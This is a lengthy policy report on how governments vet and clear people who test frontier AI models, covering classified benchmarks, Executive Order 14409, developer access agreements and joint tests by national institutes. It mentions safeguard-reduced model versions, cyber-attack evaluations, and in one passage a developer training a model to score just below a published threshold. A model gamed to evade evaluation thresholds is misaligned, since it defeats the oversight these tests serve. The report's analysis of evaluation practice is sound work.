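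The accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not mention handing over weights. Isaac and Larter list "access to our proprietary models", which could in theory include weights but more naturally means access through an interface. AISI can instead examine the inner workings of open-weight models, and its Model Transparency notice mentions experiments on them. Developers of closed models have good reason to keep the weights on their own systems, because shared weights could be stolen.

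### When the American government objects

A developer willing to share a model may still face pressure from its own government not to. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI reportedly did not get it (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them.

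Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the request and that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. An American official said the White House made the request because the companies are American and because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it let partners have the models.

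This request probably kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a group of US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

AISI's staff presumably held the same clearances throughout these weeks, but the clearances did not get them access to the model. AISI could perhaps have tested a commercially available version, but its safeguards would have hidden much of what the model could do.

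Governments can also exclude people by nationality. In June 2026, a US order barred any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Taken literally, the order applied even to a British civil servant with DV. The order proved temporary, and AISI was using Mythos 5 in July.

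### Whether developers ask for clearances

No developer is publicly known to require clearances for government testers in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't mention such a requirement in their accounts of working with government testers, and neither does NIST in its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic writes that it gave internal documents to "trusted government red-teamers" but doesn't explain how it decides whom to trust.

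AISI's notices offer pre-release access to researchers who have passed only BPSS, so a general rule requiring clearances for such access seems unlikely. A private contract could still require them for a particular model or test.

Anthropic also gives some private organisations access to Mythos, a product with fewer safeguards. It uses the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong protections against cyber and biological misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through the company's verification programmes. Anthropic, rather than a government vetting officer, decides whether to approve them.

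### Which permission opens what

In the table, "documented" means an official rule, a job notice or a published account supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the general rules or from how the work is probably done. "Need to know" refers only to the formal rule for classified information.

| Model or information | Job at an institute | Clearance | Need to know | Developer's consent |
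|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | Usual route, not essential (documented) | Not required for some jobs (documented) | Does not apply (inferred) | Required (documented) |
| Reduced-safeguard version | Usual route, not essential (documented) | No known requirement (inferred) | Does not apply (inferred) | Required (documented) |
| Reasoning traces of a closed model | Usual route (documented) | Not required for some jobs (documented) | Does not apply (inferred) | Required (documented) |
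| Weights of a closed model | Not enough (inferred) | Possibly required (inferred) | Does not apply (inferred) | Required (inferred) |
| Classified threat intelligence | Not enough (documented) | Required (documented) | Required (documented) | Not required (inferred) |
| Classified test questions | Not enough (documented) | Required (documented) | Required (documented) | Not required to read them (inferred) |
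| Classified computers | Not enough (inferred) | Usually required (inferred) | Required for the files on them (documented) | Required to install the company's model (inferred) |

The need-to-know rule does not cover an unreleased model because a company's secrets are not normally classified. The company can still ask for a similar restriction in its contract, such as a limit on how many people use the model. The entry on weights and clearance is a guess based on the SC clearance that AISI's security engineer needed to protect the institute's systems. An institute that stored a company's weights would probably want at least as much vetting for the people who ran the servers.

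For a classified test of an unreleased model, the company also has to let its model run on the government's computers.

### One model, two testers

Suppose a company lets AISI test an unreleased model for biological risk, with the safeguards off. The company keeps the model on its own servers and has agreed to let two testers use it: Ananya, the Indian researcher in London, who joined the red team after a BPSS check, and Ruth, a British biologist with DV.

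Testers with and without security clearance can ask an unreleased model the same questions. A cleared tester may have read TOP SECRET reports about the step at which a foreign weapons programme failed, but she cannot ask the model about that step if the question would reveal the secret, because anything she types goes to the company's servers. She could ask freely only if the company let AISI run the model on a classified computer.

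The two testers give the model 50 questions. Ananya marks the answers against a key that outside scientists wrote from published research, and the model gets 40 right. Ruth takes a copy of the answers into a secure room and compares them with the reports. She finds that six of the 40 rely on a published method that failed when the foreign programme tried it. By her count, only 34 answers would help an attacker. The correction could also raise the count if the key marked a working method as wrong.

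Ruth can make this comparison because her task requires those particular reports. DV alone would not have opened them.

Ananya can send the company every answer with its mark, and may be able to publish the overall score if the agreement allows it. Ruth has to write her findings on a classified system, and she cannot tell Ananya or the company which six answers failed, because that would reveal part of the intelligence. If the people who control the intelligence agree, she might tell Ananya and the company that the model is less dangerous than its score suggests. Ruth gives the company less usable detail than Ananya does, but she can give ministers a better estimate of the danger.

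### Evaluators whom the company invites

Some outsiders get extensive access without working for a government. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no shares in Anthropic. The company also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

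Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues, according to a Ukrainian news report, Syzov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. But METR depends on Anthropic's invitation, whereas a regulator can send examiners without the bank's consent.

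Reviewers who are given access can still reach conclusions that the company might not welcome. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

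Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic had much wider powers over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The company could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help rival developers. The assessment may have begun under older terms. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on the removed evidence.

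A METR researcher at Anthropic may well know more about how the company develops its models than Ruth does. Anthropic gave METR that access and can presumably end it. The researcher could not read Ruth's intelligence reports, because Anthropic cannot share the British government's secrets.

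## Classified testing and who may see the results

In the United States, a tester may have to leave her findings in a secure room even when the model she tested is a company's product. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company's unreleased model normally falls outside that definition, however valuable it is, but the questions an agency writes to test the model and the agency's results fall within it.

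Some test questions are dangerous to publish. A cyber test might ask a model to break into a program through a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and anyone who read the question would learn where the flaw is. In other tests, only the answer key is sensitive. If the key comes from a report on how a foreign unit broke into a power company, publishing it could reveal to that unit that someone was watching.

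Test results can also be classified, because a finding that a model can get into a certain type of military radio reveals a weakness in the radio. Agencies may classify a collection of public facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not. A list of 200 published hacking techniques that marks which ones a model can carry out unaided might qualify.

A document also becomes classified when someone copies classified material into it. If an engineer pastes one secret answer into a spreadsheet of ordinary test scores, the whole spreadsheet becomes secret, and colleagues without a clearance cannot open it until someone removes the answer.

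### The nuclear tests of 2024

In an early case, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began questioning Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, ran the tests in a Top Secret environment. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

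Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because American law treats most information about their design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever writes it down. Lawyers dispute how far that rule binds private citizens, but a government tester has to follow it. If a model worked out a correct design detail from physics textbooks, its answer might be classified even though the model had been given no classified information. Anthropic's scientists could not have graded such answers without clearances, and they would have had no answer key.

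Neither side published detailed results, but the partnership produced a classifier that people without clearances can use. Anthropic, which developed it with the NNSA, announced in August 2025 that it separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs it was willing to share, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. The engineers who run it don't need to know what classified information, if any, each warning sign is based on. In preliminary tests, it classified about 96 percent of conversations correctly.

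### The 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that divided testing among agencies. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, became the government's main contact for developers and was to arrange voluntary tests of models before and after release. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum also called for a plan for future classified tests of chemical and biological risks.

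This division let a small civilian institute deal with the companies and leave most of the secrets to agencies that already employed cleared scientists. But the institute's staff could not easily judge a risk if another agency held the evidence. CAISI's TS/SCI vacancies in 2026 suggest that it later wanted some people who could read the intelligence themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the NSA a much larger role. Section 3 covers models that are unusually good at finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, but not chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

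Under section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring cyber ability. They also had to decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting officials including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

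The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

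The order expressly does not require companies to obtain a licence or permit before releasing a model. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models; it thought such oversight would harm free speech and innovation.

### Who needs a clearance under the order

The order does not specify a clearance level for testers. But because the benchmark is classified, anyone who reads its secret questions or threshold, including a company's employees, must meet the usual conditions for access.

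The benchmark's classification level can only be inferred. CAISI required TS/SCI for its senior cyber specialist, whose work was close to what the order describes, so at least part of the benchmark may well be Top Secret. An agency could also write some questions at Secret level, or keep the questions unclassified and classify only the threshold.

The order also makes the government's access subject to "insider-risk" requirements, along with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that a person with legitimate access will steal, leak or damage something. Here the requirements seem meant to protect the developer from dishonest or careless officials. They are not the same as clearance requirements. Agencies could meet them by assigning cleared staff, but they could also limit the number of users, record every prompt or require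 two people to approve a download.

Testers can ask a model classified questions only if they have a copy of it on a classified computer, as the NNSA did in 2024. CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow for this, but the order does not require companies to provide a copy. A company that refused could still offer access through its own interface. The agencies could then ask unclassified questions and compare the score with the secret threshold afterwards.

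A company may have trouble learning how its model did on a classified test. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an uncleared engineer cannot receive a classified one. A company with cleared employees might send one of them to read the full assessment, but that person could not share the details with uncleared colleagues who have to fix the problem. Other companies might get only a yes or a no. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) raises the possibility that even the people who developed a model will not know its result.

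### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model tests while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's account of the story names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

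Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that the government must protect critical systems, but wanted CAISI to keep testing alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". The letter's best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI's published findings of serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses decide whether to use them.

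Other members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, according to ABC News. CAISI had not resumed its reports by 8 November, when the Associated Press described how CAISI staff reported informally to the White House. The administration did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

Stopping publication does not make a report classified. If CAISI's engineers test a model with unclassified questions and do not publish the results, a colleague without a clearance may still read the report, and a journalist may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law on public access to federal records. Officials might refuse because the report contains internal advice or a company's trade secrets, but not on the basis of classification. CAISI's halt on publication therefore does not by itself explain why an employee would need a clearance.

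### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that an official confirmed two days later that the voluntary framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the White House would not publish the framework even though it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

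Groups on the left and right pressed for the release of the White House AI framework. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations had signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories include Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets.

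Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already requested the framework under FOIA in August and sued for it on 1 September. Allen (2026) argues on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get early access, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. This claim goes further than the order, which lets companies release a model without taking part. But a company that depends on federal contracts, or remembers the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, may not feel free to opt out.

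The first documents, 132 pages that the White House science office released in mid-September, were almost entirely blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned from them only that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 30 October the government refused to release the main records, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

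Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records it withheld, which total 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal basis. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners approved to use a model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was helping to select early users more than a month before it finished the framework. The approvals apply to organisations and do not show that their employees hold security clearances.

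The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including national security. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the August report that the framework was unclassified. That report may have been wrong, only some passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the document later, which they can do even after a FOIA request if a senior official takes charge of the decision.

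The wording of the refusal is a faint clue to the classification level. The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which matches neither the "serious" damage that defines Secret information nor the "exceptionally grave" damage that defines Top Secret. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check what it requires of government testers. It could name a clearance level, repeat the order's words about insider risk or leave clearance requirements to each agency. It may also affect the British institute, AISI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes the question of whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That question is reasonable because the White House temporarily asked companies in September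 to keep new models from AISI.

### Arguments over secrecy

Even critics of the order accept part of the case for a classified benchmark. Hickok concedes that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the American government can detect. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could also use a published threshold to train a model to score just below it.

An agency can keep its test questions out of training data without classifying them, as Scale does with its private chemistry questions. Classification is the better tool if the questions would reveal an unrepaired flaw or an intelligence source, but it also excludes people whom the test's owner would be happy to consult.

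The most serious drawback of classified testing is that outsiders cannot check the tests. Benchmarks often contain mistakes. A scoring program may reject a correct answer, or the test may give a model too little time to finish an attack it could have completed. When a test is public, other researchers rerun it and find such faults. The NSA helps write the test, and its director decides which models pass. Mingyan Liu expresses concern about this concentration of authority in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

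Liu would keep the benchmark classified and add a second group of cleared assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with the relevant agencies, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu admits that the extra step would take time and resources.

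The proposal would probably catch technical errors. It is weaker as a check on the Defense Department, because the department would choose the assessors, already pays for much of their work, and includes the NSA. It also would not bring in people like Rafael, whose citizenship keeps him out of cleared work, or the many American specialists who have never held a clearance. An agency could involve some of them by inviting them to attack an unclassified version of the test, so they could find faults in the scoring software without learning the secrets.

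Smaller developers have a different complaint. A start-up cannot plan for a threshold it has never seen, and a company that releases open-weight models cannot recall them if the government objects afterwards. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. The largest companies could comment on rules that their competitors could not read. The order lets any developer ask whether its model qualifies, which is some help, but a yes or no gives a small company little idea of how close its next model might come to the threshold.

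Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction and welcomed its voluntary character. Londoño, too, worried about vagueness, specifically about how the NSA will decide which models deserve scrutiny. The agencies could clarify much of this without publishing any test questions. For example, Liu suggests that NIST write public criteria for choosing trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

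Hickok compares AI testing with drug approval and car safety, where regulators publish their criteria and outsiders can later examine the records. The comparison fits the criteria better than the test results. Crash-test results do not help anyone cause a crash, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a network may help someone break into another. There is therefore a strong case for keeping working attacks and intelligence sources secret, but a weak one for withholding the framework's rules, the testers' qualifications or a short statement of how each released model performed.

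AISI, which employs people with DV, shows that an institute can do sensitive work and still publish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. In 2026, after CAISI had gone quiet, AISI published its investigation of the Mythos 5 incident, an embarrassing failure in one of its own cyber tests. It still gives away Inspect, so outsiders can examine the software behind many of its evaluations. Outsiders cannot tell how much AISI leaves out, and its agreements with developers also limit publication, but British secrecy rules have clearly not stopped it from publishing.

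### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the voluntary system, though none of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a broad draft that covers CAISI and defines "independent verification organizations", private bodies, not government testers, that would check developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). In July they turned part of it into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

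Two other proposals would involve government evaluators more directly with AI models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes both in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

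Neither idea would automatically require a clearance. Unless Congress sets a separate standard, the ordinary federal rules would apply to an evaluator working inside a company, and the agency could label the post sensitive even if it involved no classified information. Companies would have more reason to care about that choice than they do now, because under the voluntary system a developer that distrusts the government's testers can decline to share its model.

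## Vetting at other countries' institutes and in joint tests

Other governments have set up bodies like AISI and CAISI, with quite different vetting requirements. Engineers at the Australian institute must be able to get a security clearance. In Canada, engineers doing similar work need only a basic background check, and the European Commission asks its recruits for character references. These differences can cause practical problems when institutes test a model together, because one country's clearance does not automatically count in another.

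### Australia

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and planned to have it testing frontier models by the end of April 2026. The notice for its first engineers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ai safety engineer* (2025), required applicants to be Australian citizens and able to obtain at least a Baseline clearance, or a higher one if the job needed it. The department used the same wording for a governance post, so the rule is not specific to people who test models. As at AISI, candidates do not need to hold the clearance when they apply.

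Baseline is the lowest of four levels that the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) describes in its *Security clearance definitions*. The times in the table are in business days and come from figures AGSVA updated on 26 November 2026.

| Clearance | Ongoing access up to | Median time, last 12 months | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | PROTECTED | 21 days | 20 days |
| Negative Vetting 1 (NV1) | SECRET | 70 days | 70 days |
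| Negative Vetting 2 (NV2) | TOP SECRET | 105 days | 100 days |
| Positive Vetting | TOP SECRET, including some material under extra controls | 184 days | 180 days |

An engineer waits longer than AGSVA's published times of about four weeks for Baseline, 14 weeks for NV1 and more than eight months for Positive Vetting. Under an older service charter, AGSVA (2024) started counting only after verifying that an application was complete, which it allowed 30 business days to do. AGSVA also publishes a set of lower medians, such as 53 days for NV1, but labels them with two different financial years, so it is hard to tell whether waits are getting shorter.

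The employer confirms that the candidate is a citizen, and AGSVA then investigates their background (AGSVA 2025). Applicants must list their addresses for the past five years for Baseline and the past ten for NV1 and NV2 (AGSVA). They need not have spent all those years in Australia. DSTG, the Defence Department's research arm, accepts people who have lived in the country for that period or have a "checkable background". An Australian who has just spent eight years at a London AI company could still get NV1 if AGSVA can verify those years from British records.

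The Baseline clearance required of staff who test commercial models seems to reflect ordinary government paperwork more than anything about AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) is a set of ministerial briefs released under freedom of information law. Officials marked the November 2025 brief PROTECTED, so an employee without Baseline could not have read it, although the parts now public are mostly about recruitment, computer systems and deadlines. According to the brief, the institute's staff would follow the same security rules as other public servants. The Department of Finance's *Security requirements* page also sets Baseline as the minimum for all of that department's staff.

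The head of Australia's institute needs a higher clearance. Good Ancestors' *Join the founding team*, a nonprofit's guide for applicants, lists NV1 for the general manager, though it mistakenly calls this "baseline". The official notice, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, calls for someone who can work with Australia's intelligence agencies. This fits the British and American notices, where the stricter conditions mostly apply to people likely to receive intelligence.

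### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre. The Canadian institute funds an AI Safety Lab at the National Research Council, the government's main research organisation. The lab's recruitment notices are the best guide to Canadian practice. There is no known published clearance requirement for staff in the institute's own office, which may have stricter rules than the lab.

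The National Research Council's *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)* notice, which closed on 8 June 2026, required Reliability Status. This is a basic screening that covers five years of the candidate's background, not a clearance for secret material. The council's *AI Evaluation Specialist (CS-2)* notice, for an engineer to build the lab's test systems and run large evaluations of frontier models, has the same requirement. Neither notice names the body that carries out the check.

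The council gives preference to Canadian citizens and permanent residents for both jobs, but it does not exclude other applicants. Rafael, the Brazilian researcher whom the American centre cannot employ, could therefore apply in Ottawa, although the council would probably choose a Canadian with similar experience over him.

The National Research Council does require a Secret clearance for a researcher on AI for drones, according to its *AI/ML Researcher for Autonomous Aerial Systems* notice. The council therefore chose the lighter condition for the safety lab's jobs specifically, which suggests that the lab expects to do most of its work without classified information.

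### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from developers and fine them, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements. In July 2026 the office invited applications for about 40 contract posts during 2027, some of them for technology specialists who would evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

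According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), applicants must be citizens of an EU member state, provide character references and have met any military service obligations. Rules on conflicts of interest also apply. The eligibility conditions do not include a security clearance, even for specialists in protecting model weights. But the Commission can change the job description when it appoints someone, and a specialist who joined a sensitive project might need a clearance later.

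Other EU jobs do require a security clearance. What appears to be a European Commission notice for a technology post, copied on a job board, requires EU SECRET clearance or the ability to get it. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop military equipment together, requires a clearance certificate from all its staff. Only the agency can start the process, and it may dismiss an employee who has not obtained the certificate by the end of probation (European Defence Agency's *Information Security & Secure Communication Officer*).

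The EU asks the security authority of the employee's own country to carry out these investigations, because most of the useful records are there. If the AI Office needed a clearance for a Portuguese engineer, Portuguese officials could search their own police and security files. The Commission has no domestic intelligence service that keeps such files. Once the national authority has given its assurance, the Commission decides whether the engineer may see EU classified information.

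This arrangement requires a lot of trust between governments. A German official who shares a secret with the AI Office has to accept that Portugal, Finland or Greece has vetted the readers properly. Two people who start in the same team on the same day can also wait different lengths of time for clearance, because different authorities vet them.

The office also takes staff on secondment. In late 2025, the European Commission (2025) advertised a two-year post there for experts from member states. An expert from a national cybersecurity agency might already hold a clearance, which could save time if the work became classified.

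If one of these notices doesn't mention a clearance requirement, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because governments sometimes have reason to be discreet. Official advice under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework warns that foreign powers are particularly interested in information that identifies people with clearances.

### Using a clearance abroad

A visiting tester can see another country's classified information only if the host government accepts the tester's clearance and the agency that produced the information separately agrees to release it to the tester's country. Governments often settle the general terms in an information-security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's classified material.

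Australia publishes its procedure in unusual detail. If its institute wanted Ruth, the British biologist with DV, to help mark a classified test in Canberra, it could ask AGSVA to recognise her British clearance. This option is open to people cleared by a member of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

Because Ruth is not Australian, the department would first have to waive the citizenship rule. AGSVA's *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* (2025) describes the process. The department writes a risk assessment and explains why it needs Ruth in particular, and its head or chief security officer approves the waiver. AGSVA then contacts the British authorities to confirm that her clearance is valid, and adds it to her Australian record. The waiver covers only that role, and the department has to review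 it every year.

Visitors on Defence Department business have a simpler route. AGSVA can recognise their clearances for up to 12 months if their country has an information-security agreement with Australia. The AI Safety Institute belongs to a different department, so it probably could not use this route unless Defence sponsored the visit.

A foreigner without a recognised clearance would need a waiver, which AGSVA's *Employment screening* page allows only in exceptional circumstances, for example when no Australian can do the job and the department cannot redesign it to avoid classified material. A waiver would not make the person eligible for a permanent post at the institute, because the public service's own citizenship rule would still apply. A waiver is therefore more likely to help a visitor or contractor.

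Even with a recognised clearance, Ruth could not read Australian documents marked AUSTEO ("Australian Eyes Only"), because no foreign clearance gives access to them. The agency that wrote a document can remove the most sensitive passages or change the marking so that British readers may see it. If the answer key for the biology test were AUSTEO, the institute would have to persuade that agency to do one of these before Ruth could start grading.

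AISI's application form for its biological models job asks about citizenship of the Five Eyes countries. AISI may want to know whether it could share allied intelligence with the applicant.

### What Britain and the United States shared

The British and American institutes agreed on joint work in a memorandum of 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they committed to at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and to exploring staff exchanges. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", which covers both secrecy laws and the institutes' agreements with developers. The summary contains no terms on recognising each other's clearances.

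In late 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December. OpenAI had a voluntary agreement with each of them, so neither had to get the model through the other. They ran separate tests but worked together on methods and interpreting the results, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both shared findings with OpenAI before the release.

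The American institute tested o1 with public material. For hacking, it used 40 challenges from Cybench, a collection by Stanford researchers. The model solved 45 percent of them, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. For biology, the institute used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Anyone could repeat these tests on the released model, and the British institute needed no special permission to see the questions.

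AISI withheld more. Of its 47 hacking challenges, 32 were privately developed, but it still published scores. In the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved 79 percent of the tasks suited to a technical person without security training, while the best comparison model solved 90 percent. AISI published no findings in biology.

The institutes gave no reason for that omission. The British results may have drawn on classified information, but they could equally have been unclassified and either too dangerous to publish or covered by a promise of confidentiality to OpenAI. It is also unclear whether AISI shared them with its American partner, since a government can withhold results from the public and still give them to an ally.

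Specialists from two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, also took part. They read transcripts of the models' attempts at the Cybench challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the models might manage in a real attack. Many of these specialists presumably hold high clearances, but they could draw on their experience without putting secrets into the report.

Open testing has limits, though. AISI's automated challenges included only two at expert level and none at the level of a government's hackers. The institute said such tests are hard to build because those attackers have so much skill and so many resources. Intelligence agencies know these attackers best, and much of what they know is classified.

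### Keeping joint work open

Institutes avoid most of these problems if they use public questions and a model that anyone can download. The British, American and Singaporean institutes did this in a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested it on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and compared scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that Singapore's score was 89.9 percent at first and rose to 96.2 after debugging, close to the British 94.8 and the American 96.4. If one country had classified its questions or software, the others would have found it harder to trace the discrepancy.

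The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common testing practices (UK AISI). The *AI Safety Research Scientist* notice from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists international joint tests among the researchers' duties. For a test like the one with Llama, an Australian with Baseline clearance could work with a Canadian who has only Reliability Status, because neither would need to see the other government's secrets.

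Joint work can still involve private material. On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using both public and private benchmarks. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights within days. In one test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

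*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one set of results for both institutes, unlike the o1 report, which kept each institute's tests separate. The testers also disabled some safeguards on the American commercial models used for comparison. The institutes could publish those models' scores without publishing the private tests or giving readers access to the reduced-safeguard versions.

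Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model tests, but NIST put this assessment on its website in July and updated it in August, so the halt had at least one exception. Officials may have made the exception because the model was Chinese or because AISI was a partner, but neither institute has explained the decision.
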